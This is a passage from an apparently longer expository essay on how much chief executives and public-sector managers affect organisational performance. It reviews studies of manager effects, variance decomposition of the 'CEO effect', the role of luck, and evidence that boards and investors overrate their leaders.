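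Fee and colleagues found evidence that both the board's plan and the executive who carries it out matter. After endogenous departures, policies changed more when the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. If every executive carried out the board's plan in the same way, the number of candidates should not have mattered. Fee and colleagues infer that executives' styles affect what firms do, and that boards anticipate those effects when they hire.

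A retailer that wants to close a third of its shops may have to compromise on its plan if only one candidate is willing to carry it out. If there are ten, the board can get the change it wants and fairly easily replace the leader it chose if the appointment goes wrong. A large pool of candidates therefore makes leaders' styles look more important while making any particular leader easier to replace.

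### Public offices and hospitals

Government agencies can be better places than companies to study managers who move, because many offices do the same work under the same rules. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied managers who rotated among offices of Italy's social security agency, which processes claims for pensions, unemployment benefits and other payments. Replacing a manager with one who was one standard deviation more talented raised an office's productivity by 10%.

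The data covered 494 offices and, according to Fenizia's presentation of the study, 851 managers between 2011 and 2017. Productivity meant the number of claims processed per full-time worker, with more weight for complicated claims. An anti-corruption law required managers at main offices, but not those at local branches, to move every five years. In a working-paper version, Fenizia (2020) found no sign that managers went to offices that particularly suited them or that were already improving.

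After a correction for statistical noise, differences between managers explained 9% of the variation in productivity. Lasting differences between offices explained about three times as much. The agency tended to send its best managers to its least productive offices. Fenizia estimates that sending them to the largest and most productive offices instead would raise total output by at least 6.9%. The assignment models place the most talented executive at the largest firm for the same reason.

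Better managers achieved this mainly by keeping output steady with fewer people. Staff numbers fell because older workers retired when a more productive manager took over. Anecdotal accounts suggest that some left after the new manager gave the more prestigious and better-paid tasks to others. The agency's measure of quality, which covered speed and errors, did not fall.

Workers who have retired will not return when the manager leaves, so part of the improvement could continue under an average successor. In that case, the office would lose less than 10% by replacing the manager. Studies of companies have a similar problem. Carow cites an objection by Blettner and colleagues that a manager may benefit from a predecessor's decisions, so the regression may credit the wrong person.

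By contrast, Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, found little evidence that top directors affected production in English public hospitals, even though differences in the directors' pay suggested that the market valued some more highly than others. Good directors moving to struggling hospitals could have hidden their contribution, but this did not explain the result.

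The two studies may disagree because the jobs are different. An Italian office manager directly oversees people who all do similar work, and can reassign their tasks within weeks. The head of a large hospital works through many departments and professions. Hospital performance is also harder to measure. Fenizia notes that Janke and colleagues had to combine several measures into one index, and a real effect on one part of a hospital's work could fail to show up in it.

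Evidence from Chile suggests that hospital leaders can matter. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Otero and Muñoz, 2022) found that a reform of how public hospitals selected and paid their chief executives reduced hospital mortality by about 8%. Higher pay and performance bonuses did not explain the improvement. The reform replaced older doctors who had no management training with younger chief executives who had studied management, and the fall in deaths came from hospitals whose new leaders had this training. The study did not follow managers from one hospital to another, so it does not show that individuals have a portable effect. But many of the displaced leaders were evidently replaceable, since their hospitals did better under their successors.

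### A distinct style and a replaceable leader

A manager constant compares one manager with the others who ran the same firms, so it doesn't measure the loss from replacing that manager, which depends on the best successor available now. Adams's constant would be 2.5 points whether the board could hire someone who adds 2.2 points or only someone who adds nothing.

Differences in style can also be much larger than differences in ability. Dessein and Santos explain this in *Managerial Style and Attention* with a model in which managers have limited attention. In a complex business, a manager who knows slightly more about engineering than marketing will concentrate on engineering, and one with the opposite strengths will concentrate on marketing. Their firms may end up looking very different even though the managers were almost equally capable.

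Leaders with different styles may also run similarly profitable firms. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who had started their careers in a recession invested less, borrowed less and spent less on research than others. Their firms had less volatile share prices but a similar return on assets. A board that replaced one of these leaders with someone bolder might see an immediate change in policy but no lasting difference in profits.

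The method can also understate how hard a leader is to replace, because it gives little weight to anything valuable at only one firm. Suppose Adams adds four points at North because its customers have trusted her for twenty years, and adds nothing at South, where nobody knows her. The regression gives her a constant of two points, but North loses four when she leaves. If she never leaves, as many founders do not, the researchers will not estimate a constant for her.

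## How much of the difference in profits is due to the chief executive, and how much to luck

Most chief executives run only one firm, so studies of executives who change employers leave most of them out. Variance decomposition can include nearly all chief executives. Researchers collect profit figures for many firms over many years and estimate how much of the variation is associated with the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. The share associated with the chief executive is called the CEO effect.

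The sociologists Lieberson and O'Connor started this line of research with *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972), which covered 167 American companies from 1946 to 1965. Leaders accounted for 14.5% of the variance in return on sales (profit divided by sales), according to a review by Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*. Most later American estimates in the review fall between 10% and 20%. The 1972 figure is rough, because companies then rarely used the title of chief executive. Lieberson and O'Connor counted a change of leader whenever there was a new president or chairman, which almost certainly caused many errors, in the view of Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*

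### Dividing the differences in stages

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of figures from their mean. In the traditional method, the researcher first predicts every firm's profit in every year using only the average for that year. The researcher then adds the industry's average, then the firm's, and finally the average under each leader. Each addition brings the predictions closer to the actual figures, and the researcher credits the improvement to the factor just added.

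Take two firms with two leaders each, and ignore years and industries.

| Firm | Leader | Return on assets in each year | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Diaz | 11%, 9% | 10% |
| East | Evans | 9%, 7% | 8% |
| West | Ford | 7%, 5% | 6% |
| West | Grant | 5%, 3% | 4% |

The mean of all eight figures is 7%, and their squared distances from it add up to 48. Predicting each figure from its firm's average (9% for East and 5% for West) reduces the total to 16, so firms account for 32 of the 48, or 67%. Predicting from each leader's average reduces it to 8, so leaders account for another 17%, and the last 17% is unexplained.

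If the leaders enter first, their averages reduce the total from 48 to 8, so the CEO effect is 83%. Adding the firms next explains nothing more, because anyone who knows that Diaz was in charge also knows that the firm was East. The figures cannot show whether East is a better firm than West or has just hired two better leaders.

The order matters just as much in real data. In a sample of 1,399 American firms, *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) found a CEO effect of 18.0% when leaders entered the analysis last and 52.8% when they entered first. Researchers normally put leaders last, which is cautious because it credits the firm with everything its leaders have in common, including any talent the firm has for choosing them.

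Crossland and Hambrick's *How National Systems Differ in Their Constraints on Corporate Executives* (2007) gives typical results. Quigley and Hambrick summarise its figures for return on assets in American firms:

| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Year | 4% |
| Industry | 12% |
| Company | 19% |
| Chief executive | 13% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

The 13% is the share of the total variation in firms' results that is associated with differences between chief executives. It does not mean that chief executives produce 13% of profits, or that a firm would lose 13% of its profits without one.

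### Multilevel models

Many researchers now use multilevel models, which estimate all the shares together instead of in stages. These models treat each leader's contribution as a draw from a range of possible contributions. To estimate how wide that range is, they have to allow for the differences in profits that luck alone would produce.

Suppose luck moves a firm's return on assets by about five points in a typical year, so its variance is 5², or 25. Good and bad years partly cancel, so if each year's luck is independent of the last, the variance of a five-year average is 25 ÷ 5 = 5. If leaders' five-year averages have a variance of 9 around their firms' normal levels, luck accounts for 5 of that and the leaders for the other 4. A variance of 4 means a typical leader differs from the average by two points.

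Quigley and Graffin estimated that the total variance in return on assets was 62.8, of which leaders accounted for 13.7, so the CEO effect was 21.8%. The standard deviation for leaders is the square root of 13.7, or 3.7, so a leader one standard deviation better than average would add 3.7 points to return on assets each year. That is almost half the standard deviation of all the profit figures. The share of variance makes the influence of leaders look smaller because variance is a squared measure.

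Hambrick and Quigley showed how much the choice of method matters by applying three methods to the same 315 firms and 830 chief executives. The CEO effect on return on assets was 16.3% with the traditional stages, 20.4% with a multilevel model and 38.5% with their own technique, "CEO in context".

Hambrick and Quigley developed their technique because the usual methods compare a leader's results with the firm's long-run average, which includes those same results. In their example, a firm earns 4% for five years under one leader, 8% for ten years under the next and 4% for five years under a third. The second leader raised profits by four percentage points, but the twenty-year average is 6%, so by the usual methods she added only two. They say the usual methods even rate Louis Gerstner, widely credited with saving the computer company IBM, as a poor chief executive. Their technique instead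 compares a firm's results under a leader with what the leader inherited, measured by the firm's profits in the two years before the leader started and by how highly investors valued the firm relative to others in its industry.

But two measures taken before a leader's arrival cannot capture everything lasting about a firm, such as a patent that will start to pay in three years, and whatever they miss can be credited to the leader. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, applied the technique to a sample seven times larger and again found a large CEO effect. That effect fell markedly, to about a third of the variance, once they adjusted for the number of variables in the model. It was also smaller in larger firms and for leaders who served longer.

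### Where and when the CEO effect is larger

Leaders account for more of the variation in some settings than in others. Lieberson and O'Connor found a much larger CEO effect in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding, and Crossland and Hambrick found a much larger one in American firms than in Japanese ones. Among large Swedish companies, leaders accounted for 23.8% of the variance in return on assets at private firms and 16.6% at listed ones, as Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022) report in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* They stress that unusually bad results increase the CEO effect as much as unusually good ones, so a larger effect does not mean better chief executives.

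In 18,467 annual records from 1,015 American firms, Quigley and Hambrick found that the CEO effect had risen over time on every measure they tried.

| CEO effect | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on sales, in stages | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Return on sales, multilevel | 8.6% | 20.3% | 26.4% |
| Return on assets, in stages | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Return on assets, multilevel | 13.8% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
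| Market value relative to book value, in stages | 7.4% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Market value relative to book value, multilevel | 14.4% | 19.3% | 22.4% |

The chief executive's effect grew even more when measured in percentage points of return on assets, because firms' results also became more spread out. The standard deviation of return on assets in a given year rose from 3.7 points in the first period to 11.6 in the last. Combined with the multilevel shares, this implies that the difference in return between an average chief executive and one who was one standard deviation better grew from about 1.4 points to about 5.5.

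Quigley and Hambrick suggest several reasons. Shareholders began to press for higher returns, which led chief executives to take bigger risks. Markets changed faster, and leaders had more strategies to choose from, such as moving production abroad. These explanations would also fit the growth in share-price reactions to chief executives' deaths after 1990. But the method cannot separate a leader's influence from events that merely happened during that leader's term, and such events may have become more important too.

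### What luck alone produces

Imagine 1,000 firms, each with ten years of profits and two leaders who serve five years apiece. Nobody in these firms has any influence on profit, which is a random number each year.

One leader's five years will still turn out somewhat better than the other's, and the analysis will credit the difference to the leaders. To find out how much this adds up to, let the variance of each year's luck be v. The average of five years then has a variance of v ÷ 5, and the squared difference between two such averages is 2v ÷ 5 on average. Each leader's average lies half of that difference away from the firm's, so over ten years the leaders account for

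10 × ¼ × (2v ÷ 5) = v

of the squared distances from the firm's average. Those distances add up to 9v and not 10v, because the average comes from the same ten figures and lies a little closer to them than the true mean does. The leaders therefore appear to explain v ÷ 9v, or 11%, of the variance within firms.

Counting labels gives the same answer. Calculating 1,000 firm averages from 10,000 figures leaves 9,000 independent pieces of information. Splitting each firm's decade between two leaders adds 1,000 labels. With pure noise, each added label explains about 1/9,000 of the remaining variance, so together they explain about 11%.

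Quigley and Graffin's sample of real careers had 20,348 annual records, covering 1,399 firms and 3,627 chief executives. If every profit figure were noise, then by the rule the chief executives should appear to explain (3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,347, or 11.0%, of the total variance. Quigley and Graffin replaced the profits with random numbers and found the same 11.0%.

All of this assumes that one year's luck is unrelated to the next year's. But real firms have runs of good and bad years, and leader labels can absorb these runs just as manager constants can. The next table repeats the calculation for the 1,000 imaginary firms, varying how much luck persists from year to year. If the correlation between one year's luck and the next is 0.5, a firm whose luck puts it four points above normal this year will on average be two points above normal next year.

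| Correlation between one year's luck and the next | Variance within firms that leader labels absorb | The same, adjusted for the number of labels | CEO effect in a multilevel model, as a share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 32% | 29% |

Statistical corrections remove all of the false CEO effect when luck is independent from year to year, but only part of it when luck carries over. With a correlation of 0.5 between one year's luck and the next, a multilevel model would give a CEO effect of 23%, about the size of the published estimates, even in firms whose leaders have no effect on profits.

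Real profits persist from year to year, but how much depends on the measure. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) reports correlations between successive years of 0.17 for return on assets and 0.69 for operating return on assets in large American firms. Some of that persistence may come from the leaders themselves rather than from luck.

Luck could also account for some of the growth in the CEO effect. In the analyses that add chief executives last, the unexplained share of the variance in return on sales rose from 12% in 1950–1969 to 45% in 1990–2009. If much of that unexplained variance was luck, there was far more luck in the later period that could be wrongly credited to chief executives. The multilevel estimates of the CEO effect also grew, even though they allow for luck that is independent from year to year. That kind of luck therefore can't explain all of the growth, but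 luck that lasts for several years could have contributed.

### The dispute over chance

In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) argued that earlier researchers had credited chief executives with the effects of chance. According to Quigley and Graffin's account, he found a CEO effect of 17.7% in almost 20,000 annual records of American firms. He then replaced every profit figure with a random number, leaving the firms, years and leaders unchanged, and the CEO effect averaged 13.3% over 100 trials. He subtracted 13.8%, the upper end of the range he considered plausible for chance, which left 3.9%.

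Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, reported that over 70% of the CEO effect in past studies could be due to chance. That figure comes from dividing 13.3 by 17.7, which exaggerates the effect of the kind of luck Fitza simulated. All the variation in his artificial data was luck, whereas years, industries and firms explain a good part of the variation in real data, so there is less luck that could be mistaken for the effect of chief executives.

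In Quigley and Graffin's close replication, years, industries and firms accounted for 38% of the variance, leaving 62%. Even if all of that 62% had been independent luck, the analysis would have attributed about 12% of it to CEOs, or about 7 percentage points of the total variance. The estimated CEO effect was 18.0%, so luck that is independent from year to year can account for well under half of it.

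Quigley and Graffin raised a similar objection, using adjusted R², which applies a penalty for each label in the analysis. The adjusted CEO effect was 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. In their multilevel model, the effect was 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data. They also found that leaders who had served only one year inflated Fitza's figures, because a label that covers a single year fits that year's profit perfectly.

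But their random numbers, like Fitza's, were independent from year to year, and they conceded that they had not accounted for luck that coincides with a leader's term. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors.

They expected such luck to cancel out over many leaders, because it can hide a distinctive performance as easily as create one. It does cancel in an average, but the CEO effect measures how much results vary between leaders, and luck adds to that variation. Suppose leaders' real contributions have a standard deviation of two points, and luck that lasts for a whole term has an independent standard deviation of three points. The variance of their combined results is 2² + 3² = 13, more than three times the 4 due to the leaders themselves.

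In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), Fitza used more realistic assumptions about how chance affects performance and found that the CEO effect was almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever method he used. His main point against Quigley and Graffin is sound, since a multilevel model removes only the kinds of luck it allows for. The size of the remaining effect depends on how persistent one assumes luck to be. Treating all the persistence in profits as luck also removes any real influence that leaders have for several years running.

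Another way to account for luck is to test the model on data it has not seen. If a chief executive's estimated effect reflects only a lucky year, it will not help predict other years. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* applied this test to 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Adding the chief executive's identity to facts about the firm did not substantially improve the predictions. Nearly 100 variants of the model gave consistent results.

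Leaders could still matter if the facts about the firm already reflected what they had done. *Contextualized CEO Effect* argues that the earlier data also lacked relevant information about the leaders. Adding written descriptions of chief executives' careers and their firms' circumstances to its models raised the share of variance explained in unseen data by 3.54 percentage points. This is evidence that the descriptions help to predict profits, but not that the leaders caused the difference in profits. Strong firms may simply tend to hire people with certain careers.

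### Reshuffling leaders' terms

Berry and Fowler found a way to allow for runs of luck without having to assume how long they last. They leave each firm's profits in their real order and reshuffle the leaders:

1. Calculate how much of the variation the leaders' real terms explain.
2. Put each firm's leaders in a random order, but keep every term in one piece and at its real length.
3. Calculate how much the reshuffled terms explain.
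4. Repeat the reshuffling many times and count how often it explains more than the real terms do.

Suppose a firm earns 9%, 8% and 4% in three successive years, the first two under one leader and the last under another. The leaders' actual terms in office explain 96% of the variation in profits. If we keep the profits in place but swap the order of the terms, so that the one-year term comes first, the terms explain only 43%. A single firm proves nothing, because the real order would fit better half the time by chance. But if the real order fits better across hundreds of firms, profits must be changing when the leaders do.

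Each term must be kept in one piece so that a run of good years is as likely to fall within a reshuffled term as within a real one, and raises profits equally in both. The placebo tests of executives who change firms use random assignment in a similar way.

The usual measures of a leader's effect can be misleading. American mayors' actual terms explained 61% of the variation in local employment, but randomly reshuffled terms also "explained" 61% on average, so there was no sign that mayors affected employment. The figure for reshuffled terms was still 53% after adjusting for the number of mayors.

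The table gives some of Berry and Fowler's results. The last column is the share of reshuffles that fitted the data better than the real terms did. Researchers usually want this share to be below 5% before they conclude that leaders matter.

| Leaders and outcome | Explained by real terms | Explained by reshuffled terms, on average | Reshuffles that fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives: return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41% |
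| Chief executives: operating return on assets | 14.7% | 16.8% | 71% |
| Chief executives: cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 3% |
| Chief executives: overheads relative to sales | 57.2% | 25.3% | 6% |
| National leaders: economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| National leaders, democracies only: economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | 51% |
| US governors: income in the state | 16.6% | 15.4% | 24% |
| US governors: property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 4% |
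| American football coaches (NFL): wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| Professional basketball coaches (NBA): wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | Under 0.1% |

Berry and Fowler tested whether chief executives affected nine outcomes at nearly 600 large American firms between 1970 and 2016, and found a significant effect only on cash holdings. If the outcomes were independent, nine tests would produce at least one significant result by chance alone more than a third of the time. By contrast, coaches had a significant effect on 22 of the 24 outcomes tested, from six competitions in four sports.

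### Could the test miss a real effect?

A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected an effect of a plausible size. Berry and Fowler checked this by creating artificial outcomes in which leaders mattered. The test often missed effects they describe as 5% of the variation, reliably detected effects of 15% in most settings, and almost never missed effects of 25%.

These percentages are not comparable with the CEO effects in other studies, which are shares of variance. In what Berry and Fowler call a 10% effect, the standard deviation of the leaders' contributions is one-ninth that of the noise. That is 10% of the sum of the two standard deviations, but only about 1% of the variance. On the same conversion, their 15% is about 3% of the variance and their 25% is 10%. If leaders accounted for 13% or 22% of the variance in profits, the test should have detected it easily.

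But this check probably overstated how well the test can detect differences between leaders, because the noise in the artificial outcomes was independent from year to year. Persistent luck makes real differences harder to see. The test also gets no information from some firms, such as one with two leaders who serve five years each, because swapping them produces the same two blocks of years and explains exactly as much of the variation in outcomes. Finally, Berry and Fowler assumed that leaders affect only the years they serve, so the effect of a leader whose investments pay off under a successor would be hard to detect.

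Boards that fire leaders after bad years could also distort the results, because changes of leader would then follow profits even if leaders had no influence. The link was weak in these firms. About 11% of chief executives left each year, and that rate was only half a percentage point lower when return on assets was one standard deviation higher. When Berry and Fowler simulated turnover that depended on profits, the test found an effect of leaders where there was none about as rarely as it should.

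As with Fee and colleagues' results, planned departures may explain why Berry and Fowler found no effect on profits despite the evidence from sudden deaths, because Berry and Fowler included every change of leader. They also studied large companies, whereas most of the firms in the study of sudden deaths were small. Berry and Fowler themselves mention good hiring as a possible reason for their result.

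Even where leaders clearly matter, it takes years to tell a good one from a lucky one. Adam Walsh had the best first season of any NFL coach, in 1945. In 62% of simulations in which all coaches were equally able, at least one had a first season that good. Berry and Fowler could not confirm that any coach was better than average from four seasons or fewer. The evidence was strong for Bill Belichick, who had coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons, because only 5 of 10,000 simulations produced a record as good over as long a period. By comparison, Quigley and Hambrick observed the average chief executive for between five and six years.

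### Why a share of variance is not a replacement loss

The CEO effect can be zero whether a firm would lose a little or a lot by replacing its chief executive. Suppose every chief executive in an industry is excellent, and each adds six points to return on assets compared with an ordinary manager. Profits do not change when one of them succeeds another, so the CEO effect is zero. A firm that can hire from this group loses only the cost of the handover when its chief executive leaves. But if none of the others will move, the firm has to hire an ordinary manager and loses six points a year.

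The CEO effect also depends on how much profits vary for other reasons. Suppose that differences between chief executives produce a standard deviation of one percentage point in return on assets, both in electricity networks and in oil exploration. If the total standard deviation is two points for the networks and ten for the oil companies, the CEO effect is 25% of the variance in the first industry and 1% in the second. Yet in either industry, replacing a chief executive with someone one point worse costs a firm 1% of its assets a year.

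In a very large firm, even a tiny share of the variance in profits can mean a lot of money. If the standard deviation of return on assets is five percentage points and leaders account for 1% of the variance, the standard deviation between leaders is √0.01 × 5, or half a point. For a company with $400 billion of assets, that is $2 billion a year.

The CEO effect is a single figure for a whole sample, but the replacement loss depends on who is leaving and who is available. If the standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points, as Quigley and Graffin estimate, a firm with $10 billion of assets would lose $370 million a year by replacing a leader one standard deviation above average with an average one. It would gain the same amount if the old leader had been one standard deviation below average.

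Luck reduces both figures. If half of the measured variance between leaders is luck that lasted their whole terms, the best estimate of each leader's real contribution is half of what the record suggests. The firm with the apparently outstanding leader should then expect to lose about $185 million a year, before the cost of the handover.

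## Whether boards and investors overestimate their chief executives

A board decides whether its chief executive stays, and investors decide what the company's shares are worth with and without that person. Neither knows the real replacement loss, so both act on the loss they perceive. To check whether boards and investors overestimate the loss, researchers need to learn what they believe it is and then find a measurement of the same loss, which is often harder.

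### How many people could do the job

In the summer of 2017, Stanford Graduate School of Business surveyed 113 directors of Fortune 250 companies, the 250 in America with the highest revenue. On average, the directors thought that fewer than four people, inside or outside the company, could take over as chief executive that day and do at least as well as the incumbent. They thought six people could match the chief executive of their biggest competitor, and nine could turn round a struggling company in their industry. They considered visionary founders much harder to replace than professional managers.

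Most of these answers must be wrong if the ability to run a large company is general. If we ranked the 250 chief executives from best to worst, the one in the middle would have more than 120 above them, all of whom could do the job at least as well. Only the top few would have fewer than four people above them. The directors' answers make sense only if success depends mostly on knowledge of a particular company or industry, or if the directors left out people who would never have taken the job.

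The directors also rated their own chief executives as slightly harder to replace than their biggest competitors'. A Fortune 250 company's biggest competitor is usually a large company too, so the two jobs should on average be about equally hard to fill. If directors counted their own chief executive among the six people who could run the competitor, that would account for one of the extra names. The rest of the gap may come from directors' high opinion of someone their board chose, or from their knowing more about what their own company needs.

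The school asked 18 recruiters and pay consultants similar questions, and they were modestly more optimistic about the supply of candidates. They know more executives than most directors do, but recruiters also have an interest in telling clients that good candidates exist.

The directors estimated how many people are as good as the incumbent, but not how much worse the next candidate would be. Because a company needs only one successor, even an accurate count would not measure how much it would lose by replacing its chief executive.

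The belief can affect what boards do whether or not it is true. Donatiello, Larcker and Tayan argue in *Are CEOs a Dime a Dozen or Worth Their Weight in Gold?* that directors who expect a difficult search may tolerate results and behaviour they would otherwise reject. Donatiello also thinks that the pressure to choose well makes directors cautious, which narrows their idea of who would be acceptable. If so, directors' belief that there are few suitable candidates may itself reduce the number they consider.

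### What directors mean by 40%

The most quoted figure about directors' beliefs comes from a 2016 survey of 107 chief executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies by Stanford Graduate School of Business and the executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles. Both groups answered the same question. Directors attributed 40% of a company's performance to the chief executive's efforts, while chief executives attributed 30%. For the whole senior management team, including the chief executive, the figures were 73% and 50%.

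The directors' 40% is harder to compare with researchers' estimates. Donatiello, Larcker and Tayan (2016), in *CEO Pay, Performance, and Value Sharing*, set it beside two estimates of the CEO effect, 3.9% and 29.2%, and observed that it was higher than both. But some other estimates are about as high as the directors', such as the 38.5% that Hambrick and Quigley got with their own technique.

Those estimates are shares of the variance in profits, but few directors are likely to have had variance in mind. Some may have meant a share of the profit itself, which would credit the chief executive with $400 million of a $1 billion profit. Most of that $400 million would come from having a chief executive at all, whoever held the job.

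The two figures are closest in meaning if directors were thinking of unusual results. Suppose a firm normally earns 8% on its assets and this year earns 13%. How many of the five extra points should the board credit to its leader? If leaders' contributions are unrelated to everything else that affects profits, the best simple estimate is

leader's part = unusual result × L ÷ (L + E),

where L is the variance of leaders' contributions and E is the variance of everything else. The fraction L ÷ (L + E) is the CEO effect.

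How much credit a leader deserves depends heavily on the length of the record. In the earlier example, leaders' contributions have a variance of 4 and each year's luck has a variance of 25, so the leader deserves 4 ÷ 29, or 14%, of the credit for a single unusual year. Over five years, the variance of average luck falls to 5, so the leader deserves 4 ÷ 9, or 44%, of the credit for an unusual five-year average. A director thinking of a chief executive's whole term could therefore say 40% without exaggerating. If luck tends to last for several years, the right figure is lower.

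Directors' views on pay suggest that they did not mean the 40% as the share that would be lost if the chief executive were replaced. If a company's value rose by $100 million in a year, the typical director thought it fair to pay the chief executive $2 million. If the chief executive had produced $40 million more than a successor would have, $2 million would be only 5% of the difference, and a competitor could afford to offer far more. Perhaps the directors assumed that a successor would also have achieved most of the increase, or they may simply have thought that a larger payment would look excessive.

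### Crediting leaders for extreme results

The best-known evidence that people exaggerate how much leaders affect outcomes comes from three experiments that James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich published in 1985. They called the tendency "the romance of leadership". As Bligh and Schyns describe the experiments in *The Romance Lives On*, participants read about something that had happened to an organisation and judged its cause. When the outcome was extremely good or bad, they attributed it to the leader more than to subordinates or outside events, although these were equally likely causes. This tendency grew stronger as outcomes became more extreme.

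Meindl's explanation was that people find it comforting to believe that somebody is in control. Organisations are complicated, and a leader is a simple explanation for what happens to them.

If leaders deserve 14% of the credit for a result two points above normal (0.28 points), then by the formula above they also deserve 14% for one ten points above normal (1.4 points). A larger share would be justified only if extraordinary leaders were more common than other extraordinary causes. That may be true of some founders, but the participants had no reason to assume it.

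The experiments covered blame as well as credit, so the bias does not always make leaders seem harder to replace. A board that blames its chief executive for a terrible year caused mainly by a recession will underestimate the replacement loss and may dismiss a good leader. Bligh and Schyns also summarise a 2003 study by Gibson and Schroeder, in which observers blamed senior managers more than junior ones for failures but gave both about the same credit for successes. If directors do the same, the bias will distort their view of chief executives more after bad years than after good ones.

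Two years after the first experiments, Meindl and Ehrlich tested something closer to an investor's decision by giving 111 business students a fact sheet about a successful company. The financial figures were the same for everyone, but different versions credited the success to the company's leadership, its employees, market trends or government regulation. Students whose version credited the leadership rated the company as more profitable and less risky. Investors who reacted the same way would pay more for the same profits when a leader got the credit.

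Hammond, Schyns and colleagues could not reproduce this result in *The Romance of Leadership*. They repeated the experiment with 292 business students and 448 working adults, using a new fact sheet because the original researchers had never published theirs. The explanation given for the company's success made no significant difference to ratings of profitability, risk or overall performance, even with the two groups combined. It did affect a general score for how favourably participants saw the company's performance, which averaged 7.38 when success was credited to leadership, 7.31 for employees and 6.88 for government regulation. Participants seem to have been less impressed by success that came from regulation, but no more impressed when it came from leaders than from employees.

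Two further experiments, which included failing companies and female leaders, did not support the 1987 result either. However, these replications tested how people value a company after being told why it succeeded, and did not repeat the 1985 experiments on whom people credit in the first place.

Hammond and colleagues also cite clearer evidence of the mistake from Herrmann and Felfe (2009). People who strongly tended to romanticise leaders preferred projects whose leader seemed likely to succeed, even after the researchers told them that success did not depend on the leader.

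### The search for a corporate saviour

In *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002), Khurana argued that boards make a similar mistake when they hire. He studied how more than 850 of the largest American companies hired and fired their chief executives, and interviewed many of the people involved. He found that boards increasingly wanted charismatic leaders whose fame impressed analysts and journalists, even if those leaders' experience did not suit the company.

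Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO* explains how he thinks this happened. In the 1980s, large investors began to press boards to remove underperforming managers, and people came to believe that a company's results were due to its chief executive. The press celebrated Lee Iacocca for saving the carmaker Chrysler, and most people forgot about the $2 billion federally guaranteed loan and the union's concessions.

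Between 90 and 140 of these companies needed a new chief executive in a typical year, and about a third of those appointed came from outside. Khurana calls this a "small-numbers market", with few posts and few people whom boards see as qualified. He argues that directors create some of the scarcity they complain about by using narrow criteria.

His main example is the telephone company AT&T. In 1997 its board passed over John Zeglis, an insider who knew the newly deregulated industry well, and hired C. Michael Armstrong, who ran the defence and satellite company Hughes Electronics. AT&T's market value rose by $4 billion the day it hired him. Armstrong bought cable television, mobile phone and internet businesses, which AT&T later sold at huge losses. Within about four years the company's debt had grown from $6.7 billion to $67 billion. The board gave Armstrong a standing ovation at his annual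 review in December 2000, though the shares had fallen from $60 to $18 over the previous year.

Any judgment of Armstrong depends heavily on the date chosen. AT&T's shares peaked at about $64 in 1999, when the $4 billion must have looked like a cautious estimate. By mid-2002 they were at about $10, but shares across the telephone and internet industries had also collapsed by then, so he cannot have caused the whole fall.

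The example is also hard to reconcile with another of Khurana's conclusions, that chief executives matter less than business conditions and have no stable effect on results. If Armstrong's acquisitions ruined the company's finances, the choice of chief executive mattered a great deal. The case is better evidence that boards choose badly than that chief executives make little difference.

A board that judges its chief executive accurately may still overestimate what the company would lose by replacing them if it judges the candidates poorly. If it notices only famous candidates, for example, it may overlook a capable one like Zeglis.

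### What boards' reluctance to dismiss implies

Boards' actions may be better evidence of their views than their answers to surveys. Boards rarely dismiss a chief executive, and Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated how costly they must consider a dismissal to be. In his model, a board starts with a guess about its chief executive's ability and revises it each year using the firm's profits relative to its industry and other information, such as the progress of new projects. It dismisses the incumbent when the expected gain from a typical newcomer exceeds the cost of the change.

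Suppose a firm has $5 billion of assets, and a new leader would stay for ten years. If the board puts the cost of a change at $300 million, then, ignoring discounting, it should act once it expects the incumbent to earn 0.6 percentage points a year less on assets than a newcomer would (0.6% × $5 billion × 10 = $300 million). If the board behaves as if the cost were $1.3 billion, it will wait until the gap reaches 2.6 points. Far fewer leaders look that bad, so dismissals are much rarer. Taylor worked backward, inferring the cost from how rarely boards dismiss chief executives.

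Taylor used newspaper reports to identify which departures between 1970 and 2006 were dismissals, and found that boards dismissed about 2% of chief executives a year. He could explain that rate only if the average board acted as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. An interview with him in Knowledge at Wharton puts this apparent cost at $1.3 billion. Only $300 million was a real cost to the company, including severance pay, search fees and disruption, and Taylor attributed the other $1 billion to entrenchment.

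Without entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and that shareholder value would rise by 3%. Profitability would rise by only 0.5%, because boards would still need time to recognise bad leaders, would pay for changeovers more often, and already dismiss the very worst.

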